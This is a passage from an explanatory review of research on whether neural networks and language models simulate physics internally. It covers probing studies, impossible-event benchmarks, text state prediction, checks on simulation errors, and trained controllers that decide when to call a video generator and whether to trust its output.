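The state was readable in both networks, but only the Othello network's predictions reliably changed to match an edit along the probe. The overwriting method replaces a layer's activity with the output of a second network, which was trained to translate a simulator's state into the activity that normally goes with it. This worked in Rayworld too, but apparently for a different reason. The researchers' analysis suggests that the Rayworld network shifts its recent strips sideways and gradually refines them into the next one, without computing where the discs are in space. Overwriting a layer would then insert a partly refined version of the next strip.

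Brodjian and colleagues' explanation is that training pushes a network to keep only what it needs for prediction, and predicting the next strip from a fixed viewpoint may not require the discs' positions in space. They tested this with an eight-pixel version of Rayworld in which the network had to settle on an internal state before receiving a new viewpoint. The score for editing along the probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

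Whether a network develops a simulator-like state may therefore depend less on its size than on what its training requires. However, the discs in these very simple worlds never collide, and the main tests covered only one step ahead.

A probe's success was even less informative in a simplified Othello where pieces never changed colour. The probe recovered the board perfectly from an untrained network, because the moves alone determined the colours.

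### Impossible events

Researchers can also test a network without a probe, using its predictions. If the network predicts each stretch of a video from the part before, its error should be larger when something impossible happens. Psychologists similarly test infants by timing how long they look at impossible events.

On the original IntPhys, V-JEPA scored 98.3 per cent by this measure. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder version with realistic scenery, moving cameras and objects that go out of view. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path, with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or rolls straight on. Rolling straight on is possible only without the brick, so a network can't succeed just by rating one motion as stranger than the other.

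| | Original IntPhys (%) | IntPhys 2, main set (%) | IntPhys 2, held-out set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 96.4 | 92.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | – | 53.8 | 53.2 |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. The models did poorly even though the main-set figures are each model's best result from several runs. Esmati and colleagues later reported about 55 to 68 per cent on IntPhys 2, but they used probes trained on labelled examples, which makes the test easier. None of these figures covers models as recent as GPT-6 Astra.

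The drop from 98.3 to 53.8 per cent suggests that V-JEPA's success depended on simple scenes. It does not show that V-JEPA never simulates, because the new test also requires a longer memory. A network that predicts motion well but loses track of an object when the camera turns away would also fail this test.

High scores can also mislead, because the extra error can come from the wrong part of the picture. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the error over the whole frame with the error at the place where the impossible event occurred. In 150 pairs of videos, a version of V-JEPA partway through training gave the right answer 66 times by the whole-frame measure. In 19 of those cases, the error at the place of the event gave the wrong answer. But this version did no better than guessing overall, so the example demonstrates a flaw in the measure more than it shows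 how capable networks behave. By the end of training, the two measures agreed on about 89 per cent of pairs.

### Learning by building towers

A vision-language model that simulated a tower of blocks should be able to use the simulation for more than one task. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL. Some copies learned by trial and error, proposing moves and receiving scores based on the block's placement and stability. Others learned from examples of correct moves. The researchers expected trial and error to work better, as it seems to for children playing with blocks.

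The table shows results for copies that had learned to centre a crooked block on top of a tower.

| Test | Trial and error | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Centring the top block (maximum 20) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Judging whether a tower will stand (guessing: 50%) | 62% or 79% | 62% |
| Centring a block that lies on the floor (maximum 20) | −0.2 | −0.3 |

The paper gives 62 per cent in its text but 79 per cent in its table. Both methods taught the task almost perfectly but didn't produce skills that transferred reliably. The floor task needs the same sideways correction over larger distances, so the models' complete failure on it suggests that they had learned something tied to the training pictures. Copies trained specifically to judge stability were right about 60 per cent of the time on photographs of real wooden towers, which is below the human average.

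Some failures came from the format of the answer rather than from physics. One copy had learned by trial and error to move a block both sideways and up. When the task required only a sideways move, it often gave two numbers instead of one, and it averaged 5.4 out of 20. Among answers in the right format, its average was 12.8.

A probe could distinguish stable towers from unstable ones in every layer of the original model, although the model's own judgements of stability were much less accurate. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues suspect that a few pixels along the middle of the picture are enough to tell the two apart. If so, the probe was detecting a visual cue rather than a physical judgement made by the model.

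The study tested only a limited kind of interaction. In the main experiments, the model made a single move and never saw the result. A version with three successive pictures did not transfer either, but it was also much less interactive than a child's play with blocks. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights.

Language models may use shortcuts in mechanical problems too. A pulley system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it multiplies a pull. Robertson (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, found that models' estimates of this factor rose with the number of pulleys, as if the models were counting them. Counting pulleys works for many textbook systems but fails for a rope over two fixed pulleys, which only redirect the pull and leave the advantage at 1.

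### Predicting states in text

Researchers can also have a language model simulate explicitly, by giving it a written state and an action and asking for the next state. A 2024 benchmark did this with 76,369 state changes from text games. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), GPT-4 got 59.9 per cent of the non-trivial changes right, and its accuracy over ten successive steps was below 1 per cent. This is consistent with multiplying the single-step accuracy over ten steps, which gives about 0.6 per cent. Another survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that arithmetic and changes the environment made by itself were particularly hard.

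Language models predict an environment much better after training on it. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 40,000 recorded episodes from each of two text-based games, one set in a household and the other in a science laboratory. The model then predicted the next state exactly in 99.9 per cent of cases in the household and 98.6 per cent in the laboratory. The best model they tried without this training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with three examples, managed 77.0 and 73.1 per cent. Plans that language models made in the trained household simulator worked in the real game almost as often as plans made in the game itself. But these games follow a limited set of programmed rules, and the model received a full description of the starting state.

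A newer test, *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026), covers a wider range. It tested 20 models on 1,632 tasks, mostly from software, games and business tools. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6 per cent. Average success across all the models was 43.5 per cent when an action changed nothing and 5.1 per cent when it changed things beyond those named in it. An everyday equivalent would be carrying a tray and having to remember that the glasses on it move too. Most of the tasks with these indirect effects also had long histories, so the score doesn't separate the two difficulties. The benchmark is also weak evidence about physical common sense, because working with a database is not much like handling physical objects.

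A language model that writes out one state after another is simulating in its text, whatever happens inside it. The written steps are easy to check, but they don't show how the model produces each one or whether it does anything similar when it answers without writing out steps.

### Missing evidence about internal steps

Step-by-step updating is the least directly studied of the four kinds of evidence. None of the probing studies described here tracked a network's representation of a moving object through a series of future states before the network gave an answer.

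A network's depth limits how many such steps it could take in a single pass. The large version of V-JEPA 2 has 24 layers, so if each update takes at least one layer, it could fit at most 24 updates. The half-metre fall took four updates in steps of a tenth of a second, which would fit, but 33 in steps of a hundredth, which would not. An internal simulation would therefore have to use coarse steps or jump ahead by formula, as PhysMind does between collisions. Written reasoning loosens this limit because the network runs again for every word.

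The strongest models are the hardest to examine. Probing and editing require access to a network's internal activity, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that outsiders lack this access for closed models. Researchers outside OpenAI can give GPT-5.5 or GPT-6 Astra unfamiliar scenes and compare the answers, but they cannot alter any internal representation of a ball's speed to see whether the predicted collision disappears.

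## Deciding when to simulate and whether to believe the result

A system that can run a physics engine, generate a video, apply a rule or answer directly has to choose one for each question. If it simulates, it also has to detect when the simulation has gone wrong. Detecting such failures is the last of the twelve difficulties that Davis and Marcus list.

### Checking a simulation

Anyone watching an animated pendulum swing higher and higher can tell that something is wrong. Davis and Marcus write that a program with no human viewer cannot detect such an error if simulation is its only reasoning mechanism. The simulation loop computes each state from the previous one and never checks the result against anything else.

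For example, the energy per kilogram of the ball that falls half a metre, gx + v²/2, should stay constant during the fall. With a time step of a tenth of a second, the computed energy starts at 4.90 joules and rises by 0.48 at every step, reaching 6.82 when the loop stops. A program that allowed a change of at most 1 per cent would reject this run after one step. It would accept a run with a time step of a thousandth of a second, in which the energy grows by only 0.3 per cent. But the program must be given the rule that a freely falling object keeps its energy, which the loop does not include.

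Davis and Marcus are right that a bare simulator cannot check itself, but the missing check may take only one line of code. Engineers already use simple checks, such as comparing the result of one long time step with that of two short ones, or flagging sudden unexplained speeds. These checks are better at catching numerical errors than modelling errors. For example, checking that mechanical energy stays constant would not reveal that the simulation had left out air resistance, because the check leaves it out too.

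Qualitative reasoning can provide a more general check. Engineers often model machines in the Modelica language and have software solve the equations numerically. In *Qualitative Reasoning with Modelica Models* (2014), Klenk, de Kleer and colleagues convert the same equations into constraints on signs and landmark values, then generate every behaviour the constraints allow. A correct simulation must match one of these behaviours, so one that matches none is faulty.

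In one of their examples, a car tries to pull away with its parking brake on. The brake holds until the turning force reaches 0.25 units, then slips and resists with only half that force. If a simulated wheel began to turn at 0.2 units, its behaviour would not match any path.

This check can miss errors because some of the paths are spurious. Kuipers's program allowed a frictionless weight on a spring to swing further each time, so a similar check could accept the runaway pendulum unless somebody had added conservation of energy. Klenk and colleagues remove some spurious paths by deriving extra equations. In one circuit, a capacitor is connected in parallel with a resistor and a diode. The numerical solver's two voltage equations, judged by signs alone, allow a negative voltage across the capacitor and positive voltages across the resistor and diode. Combining the equations shows that the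 capacitor's voltage is the sum of the other two, which rules this out.

The check also uses the same equations as the simulation, so it cannot detect errors in them. Klenk and colleagues mention fault-finding only briefly, since their main aim was to help engineers early in the design process.

Other researchers used logic to control simulation. In *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems*, Johnston and Williams (2007) applied coarse, general-purpose simulation to egg cracking, a problem others had tackled with formal logic. But such simulations lack the deductive flexibility of logic, so Johnston and Williams (2008) combined the two. The logical part used tableaux, a proof method that splits a problem into cases and discards those that lead to a contradiction. The combined system could build a simulation to suit the problem and reason about the result.

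### Benefit minus cost

Kevin Smith, Peter Battaglia and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a rule for how people choose between simulation and simpler methods, and Wang and colleagues adopted it for machines. For a task T, choose the strategy S with the highest value of

E[U(S, T) − C(S, T)]

where U is the benefit of using the strategy, C is its cost, and E means the expected value. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a quick rule is right 70 per cent of the time at no cost, and a simulation is right 80 per cent of the time. The simulation is worth running if it costs less than 0.1.

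The rule is hard to apply because the system must estimate these figures before it runs anything. In practice, it has to base the estimates on similar earlier questions.

The benefit also depends on what the system does with the result. Suppose a model answering directly is right 60 per cent of the time, while a video generator shows the right outcome only half the time. The model believes a right video with probability h and a wrong one with probability f, and otherwise gives its direct answer. If its direct answers are equally good whatever the video shows, its accuracy is

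0.5h + [0.5(1 − h) + 0.5(1 − f)] × 0.6

| How the model treats the video | h | f | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Always believes it | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Detects half of the wrong videos | 0.9 | 0.5 | 63% |
| Detects most of the wrong videos | 0.9 | 0.1 | 75% |

A generator that is less reliable than the model can therefore still improve the model's answers, but only if the model can distinguish good videos from bad ones.

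### Choosing between video and words

Wang and colleagues measured how much simulation helps with different kinds of question about videos of bouncing balls and of fluids trickling past sticks into containers. They ran the simulations with LTX-Video, a video generator they had trained further. When a question asked, for example, where the blue fluid would go without the pink stick, a vision-language model identified the change and an image generator erased the stick from the opening frames. LTX-Video then continued the scene from those frames, and the vision-language model answered the question from the resulting video.

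On counterfactual questions about fluids, simulation beat chain-of-thought by 10 percentage points with Gemini 3 Pro and by 17 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B. On questions about the properties of bouncing balls, chain-of-thought led by 27 points. This is expected, because the original video contains the evidence about a ball's properties, and a generated continuation adds none. Neither method was consistently better at prediction.

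The 10-point advantage is not very reliable. There were at most 116 questions of this kind, so the difference is about a dozen answers at most. Changing Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning effort when it interpreted the generated videos made about as much difference. It scored 54.1 per cent with low effort and 43.5 per cent with high effort.

Wang and colleagues then trained a router, a small network that chooses a method for each question. It receives numerical summaries of the question and of the video's first frame, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. To get training examples, the researchers had a vision-language model answer each question five times by each method and set the target to

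y = (share right by simulation) / (share right by simulation + share right by chain-of-thought)

If simulation is right four times out of five and chain-of-thought two times out of five, y is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. The system simulates when the router's output exceeds 0.53, which is the break-even value of 0.5 plus 0.03 for the extra resources simulation uses. Simulation therefore has to be right about 13 per cent more often than chain-of-thought to be chosen.

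This only approximates the choice rule, because y depends on the ratio of the two success rates and the benefit of simulating depends on their difference. Success rates of 80 and 40 per cent give the same y as rates of 20 and 10 per cent, but simulating gains 40 percentage points in the first case and 10 in the second.

The router still worked reasonably well. With Gemini 3 Pro, it sent 48 per cent of counterfactual questions to the simulator, compared with 28 per cent of property questions and 23 per cent of predictive ones, although the questions were not labelled by type. The combined system had a higher average score than either method alone. A router trained on Qwen3-VL-4B's answers also worked for Gemini 3 Pro.

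### Models left to choose for themselves

Even a capable model may need a router to decide when to simulate. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro whether each question needed a simulation, it almost always answered no.

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) found a more varied pattern. They gave nine vision-language models optional access to a simulator in four tasks: crossing a frozen lake, finding a target in a room, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The simulator was an exact copy of the task environment, so its predictions were always right. The table shows average results for five of the models.

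| Model | Attempts that used the simulator (%) | Success without access (%) | Success with access (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21 | 47 | 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 40 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22 | 37 | 33 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |

Six of the nine models did worse with access to a simulator, and only the two GPT-5 models did better, by a point or two. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered average success on every task. On multiple-choice questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and average accuracy hardly changed for any model.

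Qian and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was in using simulation, since the predictions in the four tasks were already as good as possible. Models often got stuck in loops or kept revising their plans without acting. However, part of the decline may come from the test itself. As Qian and colleagues describe the procedure, each simulated action uses up one of a limited number of turns, leaving fewer turns to act. They also found that attempts with more simulator calls succeeded less often, but hard problems could cause both the extra calls and the failures.

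A different problem arose with some of the picture questions. A model often guessed the answer and asked the video generator to show it. Even if the guess was wrong, the generator could produce a plausible video of it, which made the model more confident in its mistake. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several rival guesses and keeping the one that best fits the picture. This makes sense for generators that take their outcome from the prompt, but they did not test it.

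### A trained controller

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Meet Language Models*, trained a model to decide when to simulate and whether to trust the result. They first tested Gemini-3-Flash with the video generator Helios on puzzle questions. When Gemini could choose whether to simulate, it often didn't, even when a simulation would have helped. When it was given a video for every question, it could do worse than with none, because it relied on videos that looked plausible but showed the wrong outcome.

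Their controller is a version of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. It sees a single picture and a question with four possible answers, and proceeds as follows:

1. Decide whether to simulate. If not, answer directly.
2. Write a prompt that tells Helios what to show.
3. Accept or reject the resulting video, or mark it as uncertain. Unless it accepts the video, it writes a new prompt and tries again, up to three videos in all.
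4. Decide how much to rely on what the videos show.
5. Choose an answer.

The controller first learned from worked examples produced by a larger model that had seen what really happened. It then practised on its own. At each decision, the training program tried the alternatives and completed the answer from there. An evaluator, another model that could see the true outcome, helped to score the result:

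score = (1 if the answer is right) − 0.05 × (number of videos) − 0.5 (if it accepted a misleading video) − 0.25 (if it rejected a useful one)

This applies the choice rule. Without the last two penalties, a video is worth generating only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. The penalty for accepting a misleading video is ten times the penalty for generating one.

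Zhou and colleagues tested the controller on 636 questions about mazes and Sokoban puzzles, and on 500 questions about real scenes photographed just before something happened. They also tested versions of it with parts removed.

| Version | Puzzles (% right) | Real scenes (% right) | Questions simulated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 72.3 | 70.4 | 42.5 |
| Always simulates | 68.6 | 67.2 | 100 |
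| Does not decide how much to rely on the video | 67.8 | 66.4 | 42.5 |
| Does not verify the video | 65.3 | 64.8 | 42.5 |
| Worked examples only | 61.8 | 59.6 | 23.0 |
| Untrained model, no simulator | 33.2 | 39.8 | 0 |

Verification mattered more than choosing when to simulate. Removing verification lowered accuracy by 7.0 points on puzzles and 5.6 on real scenes, whereas simulating every time lowered it by 3.7 and 3.2. Taken alone, each of the two smaller drops could be due to chance, but choosing when to simulate also avoided more than half the simulator calls. When Zhou and colleagues replaced Helios with Wan 2.2, a better but slower generator, always simulating still did worse than the full controller with Helios.

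Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from the worked examples, which also taught the model how to answer this kind of question. The table has no version with the full training but no simulator, so it is unclear how much of the final score depends on the videos. Prompting the small model to use Helios without training it did not help, and it scored 32.5 and 38.6 per cent.

The controller accepted 92.3 per cent of high-quality videos and between 9 and 18 per cent of videos that were corrupted, incomplete or otherwise poor. But it rejected more than three quarters of the poor videos that the evaluator labelled useful. The controller may have been selecting videos for how good they looked instead of whether they contained the answer. The evaluator's labels are doubtful too, since the reported figures imply that it labelled about 95 of 100 corrupted videos useful.

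### Visual thought experiments

Both of these trained systems start from a picture. *Einstein World Models* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the method to questions posed only in words. A language model would pause while reasoning, request a short video and treat the video as a hypothesis that the model and its users can inspect. Training could include a penalty for each video. The proposal has no experiments yet, mainly because suitable questions are lacking. Nwadike and colleagues call for data that includes problems where a video does not help, so that a model can also learn when not to request one.

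Nwadike and colleagues illustrate the need with a puzzle about a juggler who throws a blue ball one metre up and a purple ball two metres up, then carefully climbs a tall ladder with a balloon balanced on her head. Where is the purple ball now, compared with the blue one? They are at the same height, because both have landed. Nwadike and colleagues suggest that a video would help a model reach this answer.

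But the question seems better suited to a rule. A ball thrown two metres up returns to the hand after 2 × √(2 × 2 / 9.8), or about 1.3 seconds, and nobody climbs a tall ladder that fast. A video would have to show the whole climb and keep track of two balls on the ground that no longer matter. A model that could estimate how long throws and climbs take would not need a video. Without such estimates, it might prompt for a video in which the purple ball was still in the air.

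### Reasoning or habit

One of Davis and Marcus's alternatives to simulation is reasoning about which theory to use. Their example is a rule that the theory of rigid objects is good enough for a child's wooden blocks but not for architecture. A program could apply such a rule to a new case and give it as the reason for its choice of theory.

Wang and colleagues' router does a similar job without simulating anything, which fits the claim that choosing a method is not itself simulation. But it relies on a learned association between features of a question and past success, and its output includes no reasons. The researchers argue that it has learned more than superficial features of the wording because it routed two nearly identical questions differently. Both asked where light blue fluid would flow if a stick were removed, but the router sent the question about a pink stick to the simulator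 and the one about an orange stick to chain-of-thought.

This rules out the simplest policy, simulating whenever a question contains "if" and "removed", but it does not show that the router's choices were well founded. The two questions also differed in their colour words and answer options, and perhaps in their first frames. Wang and colleagues do not say whether either choice was right.

Zhou and colleagues' controller comes closer to what Davis and Marcus describe. It writes its own prompts, compares the video with the picture and outputs how much to rely on the result. It followed the video in 82.7 per cent of cases where its direct reasoning was wrong and the video was right, and rejected the video in 78.3 per cent of cases where its direct reasoning was right and the video was misleading. A fixed preference for either source could not produce both figures. However, the controller learned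 from thousands of questions of the same kinds as the test questions, so it may have learned which kinds of video tend to mislead without being able to work this out for a new kind of scene.

A better test would change only one relevant fact. Suppose someone shakes a jar of marbles and asks whether the marbles are still inside. A rule is enough to answer the question if the lid is on, but if it is off, the answer depends on how hard the person shakes the jar, and a simulation may be worth running. A system that reasons about its methods should switch from the rule to simulation when the lid is removed, even if it has never seen a question about jars. None of these four studies includes such a test.

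Habit takes very little computation and may be enough for a robot that meets the same kinds of scene every day, but it is less useful for the varied questions that Davis and Marcus had in mind. The router could not process the question about the lost suitcase, because it needs the first frame of a video.
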